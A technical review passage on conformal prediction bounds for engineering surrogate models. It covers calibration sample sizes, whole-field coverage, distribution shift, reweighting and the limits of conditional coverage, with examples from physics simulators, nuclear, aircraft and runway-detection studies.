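Some surrogates also estimated their own uncertainty, often poorly. For a simulated wave, a network's own 90% intervals contained the true value only 4.5% of the time, and calibration raised this to 90.3%. For the one-dimensional equation, the uncalibrated intervals were too wide and covered 97.5% of true values, which calibration reduced to 90.9%.

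The table compares three scores for the wave network, with the wave's height scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

| Score | Observed coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 94.9% | 0.013 |
| Error divided by the network's own uncertainty | 90.3% | 0.012 |
| Distance outside limits that extra networks predict | 89.2% | 0.132 |

The third method has the lowest coverage and intervals ten times as wide as the others.

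The 94.9% is harder to explain. Gopakumar and colleagues say that some excess is expected because the guarantee is only a minimum. But without ties, marginal coverage with n calibration runs can't exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1), so the excess needs another explanation, most obviously chance. Their main text gives 100 calibration and 100 test runs for this experiment, while an appendix gives 1,000 of each. With 100 of each, observed coverage has a standard deviation of up to 4.2 percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain the 94.9%. With 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is at most 1.3 points, and chance would be an unlikely cause.

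They also tested a large network pre-trained on other physics, and a smaller version that they fine-tuned on simulations of hot plasma. Coverage was almost the same (89.95% and 89.78%), but fine-tuning cut the average interval width from 0.062 to 0.015. They calibrated the fine-tuned network on its own training data, arguing that only this kind of data matters to the user. Errors on training data can still be too small, though here the loss of coverage was negligible.

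*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that map one physical field to another. With 200 calibration cases and a 90% target, observed coverage was 89.11%. The paper attributes the shortfall to the small calibration set, which is plausible because realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points with 200 cases.

### What additional calibration runs change

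In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) studied surrogates that produce several possible futures instead of one. They simulated four systems on a 64 × 64 grid: a swirling flow that gradually smooths out, a fluid driven by buoyancy, a quantum fluid, and a pair of reacting chemicals that form spots, spirals or mazes. For each system, they trained two kinds of surrogate and used them to predict 100 time steps ahead.

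Before calibration, the surrogates' 90% ranges covered 34% to 87% of the true values, and the shortfall usually grew with time. Greenbury and colleagues then calibrated each cell on about 100 new simulations, dividing each error by the spread of the predicted futures. Coverage on the test runs rose to 90–92% for the first three systems.

They also repeated the calibration with 9 to 100 runs, drawing 20 random subsets of each size. Average coverage at the 90% target was between 87% and 96% for every size. Part of that range comes from rounding, because with 15 runs the conformal rule has to use the largest error, which gives a marginal coverage of 15/16, or 93.8%, while 20 runs give 19/21, or 90.5%.

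More runs mainly improved the intervals' quality, measured by a score that adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's width (lower is better). With the smallest sets, this score was up to twice its value at 100 runs for three systems, and 8 to 24 times for the chemical one. With 50 runs, the scores for the first three systems were within 4% of their values at 100.

The 87% to 96% range doesn't show that nine runs are enough for reliable coverage, because it describes averages over 20 subsets and very many cells. For one cell and one set of nine runs, the bound is the largest of the nine errors, and its realised coverage is below 80% in about 13% of such sets (0.8⁹).

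The chemical system was the exception. Coverage was 98% to 99% on the 24 test runs, but 89% to 92% on another 48 runs from the same simulator. In the second group, four or five runs with maze, spiral or spot patterns had coverage below 80%, which lowered the average. The test set contained no such runs. Greenbury and colleagues estimate that this would happen about one time in ten.

Each test run contains hundreds of thousands of cells, but the intervals for those cells largely cover or miss the true values together, because one unusual pattern makes the surrogate wrong across much of the grid. The amount of evidence therefore depends mainly on the number of runs. Coverage averaged over 20 million cells can be as uncertain as coverage measured on a few dozen independent cases.

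Calibration also could not make a poor uncertainty estimate informative. It widened the typical interval by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 for the easiest system and 8 to 18 for the chemical system. For the chemical system and the quantum fluid, the calibrated interval was wider than the full range of the true field at 2% to 8% of grid points.

### Gaussian processes for a nuclear steam generator

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that returns a prediction and an uncertainty estimate, which grows with distance from the training cases. Its usual 90% interval is valid only if its statistical assumptions suit the problem. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) replaces that interval with one based on the jackknife+, the leave-one-out method that Hatstatt and colleagues tested. The new method, called J+GP, divides the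 error on each left-out case by the surrogate's uncertainty estimate.

Their industrial example comes from the French electricity company EDF. Deposits can clog the steam generators of a nuclear reactor, and a slow simulation predicts how fast this happens. The surrogate has seven inputs, and the data consist of 800 training runs and 200 test runs. The table gives the range of results over different settings of the surrogate, for a 90% target:

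| Interval | Observed coverage | Average width (units of the output) |
|---|---|---|
| The Gaussian process's own | 85.0% to 96.0% | 1.63 to 4.72 |
| J+GP | 83.5% to 86.5% | 1.33 to 2.35 |
| Min-max version of J+GP | 86.5% to 92.0% | 1.73 to 2.67 |

The J+GP intervals fell short of their target coverage at every setting. This doesn't violate their guarantee, which is only 80% for a 90% target. All the settings share the same 200 test cases, so chance in which cases were drawn may explain part of the shortfall. But at the worst setting, the Clopper–Pearson interval for coverage has an upper limit of 88.4%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

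The min-max version is more conservative because it starts from the lowest and highest predictions of the refitted surrogates. It has a full 90% coverage guarantee and its coverage came closer to the target, but its intervals were wider.

Jaber and colleagues accept coverage of 88.6% or more as consistent with 90%. They derive this threshold from the Beta law, so it allows for random variation from the 800 training runs but not from the 200 test runs, where the variation is about twice as large. A threshold allowing for both would be about 87%, which J+GP would still miss.

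The shortfall matters for later work because *AK-MCS-C2* (2026), a method for estimating the probability of failure, builds on the J+GP intervals and assumes that their marginal coverage holds.

### Covering each point or the whole field

Suppose a surrogate predicts the pressure at 32 points on a surface, and each point has an interval with 90% coverage. On average, 3.2 of the 32 true values fall outside their intervals. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 32 are inside is 0.9³², or 3.4%.

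The table extends the calculation. The last two columns show the coverage each point would need for the whole field to have 90% coverage, and the fewest calibration cases that give a finite bound at that level.

| Independent points | Chance that all are covered, at 90% each | Coverage needed at each point | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 10 | 35% | 98.95% | 95 |
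| 32 | 3.4% | 99.67% | 304 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.89% | 949 |

Neighbouring points in a real field usually have similar errors, so whole-field coverage is normally better than this. If all the points always missed together, it would be 90%. But 90% coverage at each point doesn't guarantee any whole-field coverage. If ten points each missed 10% of the time and never together, every field would have exactly one miss, and whole-field coverage would be zero.

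Whether this matters depends on the use. A forecaster who wants tomorrow's temperature in one town needs only the interval for that point. An engineer checking that stress stays below a limit everywhere on a panel needs the intervals to hold across the whole field, because a crack could start at a single uncovered point.

### Building a set that contains the whole field

A simple solution is to score each calibration run by the largest error in its field, after dividing the error at each point by the typical error there. The conformal procedure then works as usual, and the resulting band contains the entire true field for about 90% of new runs, however many points the field has.

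The band can be very wide, because it ignores the fact that errors at different points move together. Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, use that dependence to build smaller sets:

1. They compute the surrogate's error field for each of a set of held-out cases.
2. A singular value decomposition finds a small number of patterns that, mixed in different amounts, reproduce nearly all the variation in these fields. In one example, 32 patterns stand in for 1,024 grid points, so 32 numbers describe each error field.
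3. They enclose these numbers in a tilted box or a more flexible shape called a zonotope, and choose a central point inside it.
4. They shrink the shape towards that point and record when each calibration case falls out. This is the case's score, and they stop shrinking when about 90% of the cases are still inside.
5. For the small remaining patterns, they add a box that contains every calibration case.
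6. They convert the result back into a set of fields and add it to the new prediction.

Gray and colleagues compared their two shapes with the largest-error method on four combinations of equation and surrogate. At a 90% target, their sets contained the whole true field in 86.8% to 91.4% of cases, and the largest-error bands did so in 86.0% to 89.4%. The example with 1,024 points is a surrogate for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. It used 1,025 cases to find the patterns, 500 to calibrate and 503 to test. In that example, their sets were 14 to 21 times smaller than the largest-error bands, measured by average area in two-dimensional projections.

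Their argument for the guarantee has a gap at step 5. The extra box contains every calibration case by construction, but a new case can fall outside it. With 500 calibration cases, the chance of this is 2/501, or 0.4%, for each remaining pattern, and there can be hundreds of patterns. Drawing the box around the cases that supplied the patterns and counting any calibration case outside it as a miss would close the gap. The loss of coverage seems small in practice and probably isn't the main reason for the shortfalls, since the largest-error bands, which don't use such a box, also fell short in all four comparisons.

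### Runway boxes and flight-test alarms

Even four outputs can require joint coverage. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), some of them from Airbus, trained networks to predict the four coordinates of a box around the runway in aerial images. A landing system would crop the image to this box, find the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the calculation can fail.

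The error on each side of the box is how far the true runway extends beyond the prediction, either in pixels or as a share of the box's size. Each side is then moved outwards by a conformal bound. To cover all four sides at once, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of outputs, so each side gets a 97.5% bound for 90% coverage of the whole box. If the sides miss independently, the correction is only slightly conservative, because 0.975⁴ is 90.4%.

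The scores come from pairs of predicted and true boxes, so the bound does not cover runways that the network fails to detect. A certifier would need a separate limit on missed runways. Zouzou and colleagues also propose an accuracy measure that counts a detection only if the widened box contains the whole runway and still fits it closely, so a network cannot score well by using very wide margins.

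Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrated an alarm rather than an interval. During test flights of aircraft whose exact behaviour is uncertain, the alarm should sound at least 0.25 seconds before a flight becomes unsafe. The experiment simulated a rudder manoeuvre and counted a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g or more as unsafe. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and checks whether that state is closer to past unsafe flights or to safe ones. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights.

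They calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe simulated flights, which can support a miss rate no lower than 1/51, or about 2%. They repeated the calibration with ten sets of flights and tested on 500 others. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. A variant that used the predicted acceleration directly went slightly above it, which they attribute to averaging over only ten repetitions. This explanation is reasonable because, with 50 calibration flights and a 10% limit, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4 points between sets.

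For an alarm, the equivalent of interval width is the share of safe flights it interrupts. Feldman and colleagues plot this too, and their monitor did better than all the alternatives except that same variant, which requires the safety limit in advance.

### Coverage follows the method, width follows the surrogate

When the calibration and test cases come from the same source, the observed coverage of split conformal bounds is usually within a few percentage points of the target, whether the surrogate is good or bad. Larger departures have identifiable causes, such as a small number of independent runs or the jackknife+'s weaker guarantee. Some variation in coverage from one calibration set to another is unavoidable. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) proves that the Beta law for realised coverage also applies to surrogates that predict whole fields,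 if their scores have a continuous distribution.

Interval widths differ far more than coverage does, but the studies measure them in incompatible units, so an engineer can compare widths only within a study.

Some results are also hard to judge. Gopakumar and colleagues report coverage to two decimal places without confidence intervals, draw only one calibration set of each size, and state conflicting calibration sizes for the wave and plasma experiments. Feldman and colleagues show miss rates only in a plot and don't say how many of the 500 test flights were unsafe, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Jaber and colleagues also omit confidence intervals, but they give the sample sizes needed to calculate them. Greenbury and colleagues show the variation in coverage most clearly, because they repeat the calibration and report coverage separately for different patterns.

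The table includes the two aircraft-structure studies for comparison. The wing study's case numbers and the fuselage study's test numbers are inferred from the published results.

| Study and task | Calibration and test cases | Target | Observed coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacasa and colleagues, fuselage reserve factors | At least 11,000 test cases | 95% | Confidence intervals within 94.6% to 95.6% | About ±0.05 on a scale of 0 to 5, in a 90% illustration |
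| Ladrón and colleagues, wing fatigue life | About 87 and 84 | 95% | 95.2% | ±13.5% |
| Gopakumar and colleagues, physical fields, each cell | Mostly 1,000 for calibration | 90% | 89.2% to 94.9% | 0.002 to 1.34 in normalised units |
| Greenbury and colleagues, four physical systems, each cell | About 100, and 20 to 24 | 90% | 90% to 92%; chemical system 98% to 99% | 1.1 to 18 times the uncalibrated width |
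| Jaber and colleagues, steam-generator clogging, J+GP | 800 (also used for training) and 200 | 90% | 83.5% to 86.5% | 1.33 to 2.35 in the output's units |
| Gray and colleagues, whole fields | 500 and 503 in the Burgers example | 90% of whole fields | 86.8% to 91.4% | 14 to 21 times smaller than the largest-error band in the Burgers example |
| Feldman and colleagues, flight-test alarm | 50 unsafe flights, and 500 flights | Several miss rates | Average miss rate below the limit | Not applicable |

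## When does the coverage guarantee stop holding?

The guarantee holds when the error on a new case is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. This condition often fails for engineering data, for example when engineers reuse the calibration data to tune the surrogate, draw many calibration cases from a few parts, apply the surrogate to a new kind of mission, or discard cases for reasons they can't check on a new part. Even when the condition holds, a bound calibrated on a simulator's output covers only that output, not the real object's behaviour.

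### Reusing the calibration data

Tuning a surrogate on the calibration set makes the bound too small, and the loss of coverage grows with the number of options tried. Suppose ten surrogates are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the engineer computes a 95% conformal bound for each from the same 100 calibration cases. If the engineer keeps the surrogate with the smallest bound, marginal coverage falls to about 91.3%. With 1,000 calibration cases, it falls only to 93.9%. Real surrogates tend to make similar errors on the same cases, so the loss would usually be smaller.

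Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured how much coverage is lost in image classification when a conformal method is tuned on the calibration set itself instead of on separate data. They tested seven methods with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% coverage target. The loss was negligible for methods that tune a few settings but large for two that adjust many parameters, one of which rescales the score of every image class separately. On a bigger image collection, that method's loss fell by about half as the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images. *SpeedCP* (2025) reports a similar check with two tuned settings, where tuning on half of the calibration set and calibrating on the other half made little difference.

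These results are reassuring for simple tuning, but the wing study had only about 87 calibration cases. The upper limit on coverage loss that Zeng and colleagues prove is too loose to rule out a substantial loss with so few cases. With 100 cases, the limit is more than eight percentage points even for a single fixed setting, where the true loss is zero.

The remedy is to use a separate tuning set or, if data are scarce, cross-validation within the training set. Ladrón and colleagues could have tuned their networks by leaving out one of the five training missions at a time, and used the sixth only for calibration.

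### Many cases from few parts

Cases from one part, mission or simulation often have similar errors, but the conformal calculation counts each case as separate evidence. Suppose five parts each supply 20 calibration cases, and all 20 errors on a part are identical. A 95% interval uses the 96th smallest of the 100 errors, which is the error of the worst part. A new part is worse than all five with probability 1/6, so marginal coverage is 83% instead of 95%. Errors within a real part differ somewhat, which makes the loss of coverage smaller.

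If a random split puts time steps from the same simulation into both the calibration and test sets, observed coverage will be close to the target. That result applies to more time steps from those simulations and is little evidence of coverage on a new simulation.

The remedy is to calibrate by cluster, using one score for each part, mission or simulation. If the score is the largest error in the cluster, the bound covers every case in a new cluster at least 95% of the time. If the engineer only needs to cover a randomly chosen case from a new cluster, the score can be the error of one random case from each calibration cluster, which gives a smaller bound.

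In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh use the largest error for surrogates that predict how a machine such as a drone will move. Successive positions in one flight depend on each other, but separate simulated flights are independent, so each flight gets a single score, its largest error. This also needs less calibration data. For a drone surrogate with 1,200 outputs and a target of 99.99%, their method needed about 10,000 calibration cases, while an earlier method that bounded every output separately would have needed at least 24 million.

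The cluster should match the intended use. For a bound on new missions, the cluster is the mission, and a 95% bound needs at least 19 of them. The wing study had seven missions, which could support a bound of at most 87.5% (7/8), even if none were needed for training. The bound also assumes that the next mission resembles a random draw from the same source, which may not hold because engineers choose missions on purpose.

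### New missions, operators and designs

New cases may not resemble the past cases used for calibration. Another operator might fly lower or carry heavier loads, which might increase the surrogate's errors.

Suppose every error becomes half as large again, while the engineer keeps the old 95% bound. The loss of coverage depends on the distribution of the errors:

| Distribution of the calibration errors | 95% bound | Coverage after errors grow by half |
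|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 63.3% |
| Bell curve, signs removed | 1.96 | 80.9% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.00 | 86.4% |
| Heavy-tailed (share above x is 1/x²) | 4.47 | 88.8% |

In the exponential case, the share of misses rises from 5% to 13.6%. An engineer who knew about the change could restore 95% coverage by making the bound 1.5 times as large. A relative-error bound of 13.5% would become 20.3%, and the lower limit for a prediction of 20,000 flights would fall from 17,621 to about 16,630.

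Shift can also raise coverage. If the exponential errors shrank by a third, the old bound would cover 98.9% of cases. Without outside knowledge, an engineer can't predict whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The intervals covered 85.2% of the transfers when the records stayed in time order, and 89.9% after the records were shuffled to remove any drift. In another test, they used the 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in all other counties, and coverage was only 74.3%.

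### Reweighting the calibration cases

If engineers know how the mix of inputs will change, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble future ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight of an input x as the ratio of its probability density in future use to its density in the calibration data:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

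For a new case with input x, calibration case i then gets this share of the total weight:

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new case's share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to a hypothetical infinite error. The bound is the smallest calibration error for which the shares of all errors up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

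Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups whose frequencies change. Suppose 80 of an aircraft's 100 calibration cases come from high-altitude missions and 20 from low-level ones, and a new operator will fly equal numbers of each. A high-altitude case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a low-level case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the largest errors all come from low-level missions, the 95% bound moves from the fifth-largest calibration error to the second-largest.

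Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A common formula for it, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 64 cases here instead of 100. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage therefore varies more than it would with the same number of unweighted cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% target, and created a shift by resampling the test cases in favour of certain frequencies and airflow conditions:

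| Method and test cases | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary conformal, shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true density ratio, shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated density ratio, shifted | 91.0% |

The guarantee requires the true density ratio, which engineers rarely know. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024), which studies the realised coverage of a single bound after such a shift, also assumes the ratio is known. To estimate it, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones and converted its probabilities into weights. This method needs the new inputs but not their true outputs, so it suits a surrogate for missions, where planners know the flight parameters before anyone runs a simulation.

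The guarantee also requires the relation between inputs and true values to stay the same. The wing surrogate doesn't take the material as an input, because all its locations are made of the same material. A wing in a different alloy could have the same flight parameters and stresses but a different fatigue life, and no weighting of the inputs would correct for that.

The calibration data must include cases like the new ones. If a new operator flies at altitudes that are missing from the calibration set, there are no similar cases to give more weight. With the true ratio, a new case that holds more than 5% of the total weight gets an infinite 95% bound, which is a useful warning, but an estimated ratio can hide that warning. In the noise experiment, one classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped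 its probabilities at 0.99. In safety work, an engineer should treat such an input as having no bound.

### When the change is unknown

Barber and colleagues drop the requirement to know the ratio. The engineer fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, with higher weights for more trusted cases, and the marginal coverage is then at least:

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(R, Rⁱ)

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. R is the list of all n + 1 errors, and Rⁱ is the same list after swapping the new case with case i. The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the data are exchangeable, swapping cases does not change the distribution of the errors, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds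 whatever the weights.

The theorem's lower bound on coverage can be loose. If errors are independent and exponential, and their mean is 50% larger at test time than in calibration, swapping the test error with a calibration error changes the joint distribution of the errors by a total variation distance of 0.2. With 100 equally weighted calibration cases and a 95% target, the theorem then guarantees coverage of about 75%, while actual coverage is about 87%.

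When data arrive in order, a natural choice is to reduce each case's weight by 1% for every step into the past. If the process changed suddenly k cases ago, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% after 100 cases and 5% after 300. These weights raised coverage on the electricity records from 85.2% to 89.0%.

An engineer can't compute the coverage loss for a real surrogate because the distances it depends on are unknown, so the theorem helps in choosing weights but doesn't certify a coverage figure. Design data also have no natural time order, but the engineer can weight missions by their similarity to the planned ones, as long as the weights are set before looking at the errors. Barber and colleagues note that if a new case has nothing in common with the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

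### What similarity tests can show

Conformal coverage only requires the calibration cases to resemble future ones, because training is over before calibration starts. It doesn't depend on whether the training set resembles the test set, a comparison that Ladrón and colleagues took as further assurance about their error bound. A surrogate trained on very different missions would have larger errors, but a bound calibrated on missions like the future ones would still be valid, though wide. The training and test sets can also match perfectly because both come from the same seven missions, while next year's missions differ from both.

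Comparing the right sets of errors is better, but a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose there are 84 errors from the old missions and 84 from the new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the tests in the wing study, compares the share of errors below each value in the two sets and uses the largest gap. At the usual 5% level, it rejects equality only if this gap exceeds 0.21. If the errors are exponentially distributed and the new ones are 50% larger on average, the true gap is 0.15, so the test would miss the change more often than not.

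A significant difference between the old and new data doesn't prove that the bound has failed, because the inputs may have changed in ways that don't affect the errors. Barber and colleagues give an example of a regression whose inputs drift over time, where the old and new data are easy to tell apart but the errors are almost indistinguishable.

A more direct check is to run the slow simulation on a sample of new missions and count the misses, meaning results that fall outside the bound. If the bound still has 95% coverage, nine or more misses in 84 cases occur 2.5% of the time. If the errors are exponentially distributed and have grown by half, that many misses occur 82% of the time. The engineer can use the same 84 cases to calibrate a new bound.

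### Discarding and choosing cases

A bound calibrated on selected cases is guaranteed only for new cases that would pass the same selection. An engineer can't always check this. The wing study, for example, kept only cases whose true fatigue life fell within a range, and the true life of a new part is unknown. Suppose an engineer accepts parts based on predicted life, and 10% of the accepted parts have true lives outside the range. If the bound covers 95% of the parts inside the range and 50% of those outside it, its coverage for accepted parts is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

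Discarding extreme or implausible results, as in the wing study, has a similar effect, because the discarded cases are often the difficult ones. An engineer can avoid this bias by counting discarded cases as infinite errors. If 3 of 100 calibration cases are unusable, the 95% bound becomes the second-largest of the 97 usable errors, whereas dropping the three would give the fourth-largest. With five unusable cases, the bound is infinite.

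Selection can also happen after calibration, when engineers use the surrogate to search for a good design. The design with the longest predicted life is likely to be one whose life the surrogate overpredicted. Suppose 20 designs have the same true life, the errors are independent, and each 95% interval misses 2.5% of the time because of overprediction and 2.5% because of underprediction. The chance that the interval for the design with the longest predicted life contains its true life is about 0.975²⁰, or 60%.

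Ordinary reweighting assumes that the distribution of new cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't restore the coverage guarantee when the choice of new cases depends on the earlier data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses weighted methods for this "feedback" shift. For a handful of chosen designs, it is simpler to run the slow simulation on each of them.

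### The simulator and the real object

When the true values come from a simulator, the bound leaves out the simulator's error, as the wing study's bound leaves out the error in Miner's rule. The same limit applies to the flight-test alarm that Feldman and colleagues calibrated on simulated flights with randomly drawn aircraft parameters. Their guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is another draw from the simulated range, so the stated miss rate no longer applies if the aircraft's behaviour lies outside that range. The miss rate is also an average over possible aircraft. In their model, an aircraft with given parameters always follows the same flight path for a given manoeuvre, so the alarm would either work every time or fail every time for that aircraft on that manoeuvre.

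Faza, Hallez and Moens (2026), in *Trustworthy Direct Interval Propagation via Conformal Prediction in Neural Network Surrogates*, measured the effect of calibrating on approximate data. Their surrogates take a range of inputs and predict the range of possible outputs. In a simple one-dimensional problem, they calibrated three surrogates on exact output ranges and again on ranges estimated from individual data points, with a 95% target:

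| Calibration cases | Coverage, exact calibration data | Coverage, approximate calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.9% to 99.2% | 84.0% to 95.5% |
| 25 | 99.6% to 99.7% | 92.4% to 97.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% to 99.8% | 93.4% to 97.4% |

Two of the three surrogates fell below the target at every size, although the paper calls the loss limited. Its measure also gives partial credit when a predicted range covers only part of the true one, so the share of true ranges covered completely would be lower.

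Hashemi and colleagues measure the gap between simulator and reality as the total variation distance τ between the distributions of the surrogate's errors on simulated and real flights. A bound that covers 95% of simulated flights covers at least 95% − τ of real ones. To guarantee a given coverage in reality, they raise the calibration target by τ, plus a small correction for sample size.

They tested the method on a drone and on an unstable oscillator. The table shows how often the largest scaled error stayed below the bound:

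| System | Target | Allowed gap τ | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, moderate shift | 80% | 0.15 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Drone, larger shift | 70% | 0.25 | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The correction worked in all three tests, but the distance measure keeps the coverage targets low for safety work. Since the calibration target can't exceed 100%, a 95% guarantee is possible only if τ is below 0.05. For exponential errors that grow by half, τ is 0.148 and the method gives no finite 95% bound, although a bound 1.5 times the original would be enough. Other distance measures can avoid this limit, but they need more calibration data.

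The "real" systems in these tests were the same simulators with more random noise. Hashemi and colleagues estimated τ by comparing 300,000 flight paths from each version. Physical tests are far scarcer, and with 100 of them, the measured gap between two error distributions can be off by about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is nearly three times the largest gap allowed by a 95% coverage target.

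An engineer can also bound the two errors separately. Suppose the surrogate's predicted life is at most 1.15 times the simulator's, and the simulator's is at most twice the measured life, each in 97.5% of cases. Both limits then hold in at least 95% of cases, and a prediction of 20,000 flights gives a lower limit of 20,000 / (1.15 × 2), or about 8,700. Most of the reduction comes from the simulator's error, so eliminating the surrogate's error would raise the limit only to 10,000.

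A simpler approach with 100 physical tests is to use them as the calibration set and score the surrogate against the measured results. The conformal bound then covers the errors of the surrogate and the simulator together. For fatigue life, a 95% bound of this kind would require testing at least 19 parts until they crack, under loads like those the new parts will meet.

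## Does 95% coverage overall mean 95% in the cases that matter most?

No. The guarantee applies to average coverage over all new cases, so very high coverage of easy cases can make up for poor coverage of difficult ones.

Suppose 90% of an aircraft's parts are ordinary and 10% are critical. The surrogate's errors are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1% for ordinary parts and 5% for critical ones. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% bound for all parts together is 4.5%. It covers 98.9% of ordinary parts but only 59.6% of critical ones. Out of 1,000 parts, about 50 fall outside their intervals, and 40 of those are among the 100 critical parts.

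*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. Statisticians call coverage within a group or at a particular input conditional coverage.

In both aircraft studies, errors tended to be larger where failure was less likely (long lives on the wing, high reserve factors on the fuselage), so a single bound is probably conservative for the most dangerous cases. But Lacasa and colleagues found that errors were much more scattered at four of the fuselage's stringers, the stiffeners that run along its length. An interval calibrated on the whole fuselage would cover a smaller share of cases there than elsewhere.

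Ladrón and colleagues report coverage only for the wing test set as a whole. No location has more than four test cases, so the four cases that fell outside their intervals could all be at one location, where coverage would then be zero.

### Why no method can promise 95% at every input

Ideally, an interval would have 95% coverage at every possible input, but no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014), while *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues.

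The proof relies on the fact that a finite data set can't rule out unexpected behavior in a region too small to contain any of its points. Suppose an engineer has 100 calibration cases and wants an interval for a part with inputs x.

1. Draw a region around x so small that only one case in a million falls inside it.
2. Imagine a world in which parts inside this region last exactly 7 flights, and everything outside it is unchanged.
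3. The chance that any of the 100 calibration cases falls in the region is at most 1 in 10,000. The data therefore almost always look the same in the imagined world as in the ordinary one.
4. A method with guaranteed 95% coverage everywhere must include 7 flights in its interval at x at least 95% of the time in the imagined world. Since it sees the same data, it must do so about 95% of the time in the ordinary world too.
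5. The same argument applies to 8 flights, or 8 billion. The interval must contain every conceivable value about 95% of the time, so its average length is infinite.

A rule that gives an unlimited range to a random 95% of predictions and an empty range to the rest meets the 95% coverage requirement but is useless.

The result applies to inputs that vary continuously, where the same value almost never occurs twice. If an input has only a few fixed values, such as a location code, the engineer can collect many cases for each value, so the result doesn't apply. Methods can also approach 95% coverage at every input as the data grow if the errors change smoothly from one input to the next, but an engineer would have to justify that assumption.

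For most surrogates, a coverage rate such as 95% only makes sense for a group of inputs. Ladrón and colleagues, for example, treat fatigue life as a deterministic function of its inputs, so the same inputs always give the same life. Once the surrogate and the bound are fixed, each input is either always covered or never covered.

Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of cases. An engineer can achieve this by raising the overall target to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. In the example above, the 99.5% bound is 15%, which gives the critical parts 95% coverage but is five times as wide as the ordinary parts need. A 99.5% target also requires at least 199 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without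 assumptions about the data distribution, so the practical approach is to name the important groups in advance.

### A separate bound for each group

The simplest method, called Mondrian or group-balanced conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately. The engineer defines the groups before looking at the calibration errors, sorts the errors within each group, and applies the usual conformal rank rule to each list. A new part gets the bound for its group. The ranking argument then works within each group, so every group has at least 95% marginal coverage.

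Calibrating each wing location separately requires more data. Suppose each of the 38 locations has 20 calibration errors, 760 in total. The pooled 95% bound is the 723rd smallest error, which leaves 37 errors above it. Those 37 could include all 20 errors from one location. Separate calibration prevents this, but with only 20 errors per location, each location's 95% bound is its largest error.

Such a bound is unstable. If the errors are exponentially distributed, it is on average 20% above the true 95th percentile, and its standard deviation is about a third of its mean. Each location has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of coverage below 95%, so the engineer should expect about 14 of the 38 locations to fall short, including four or five with coverage below 90%.

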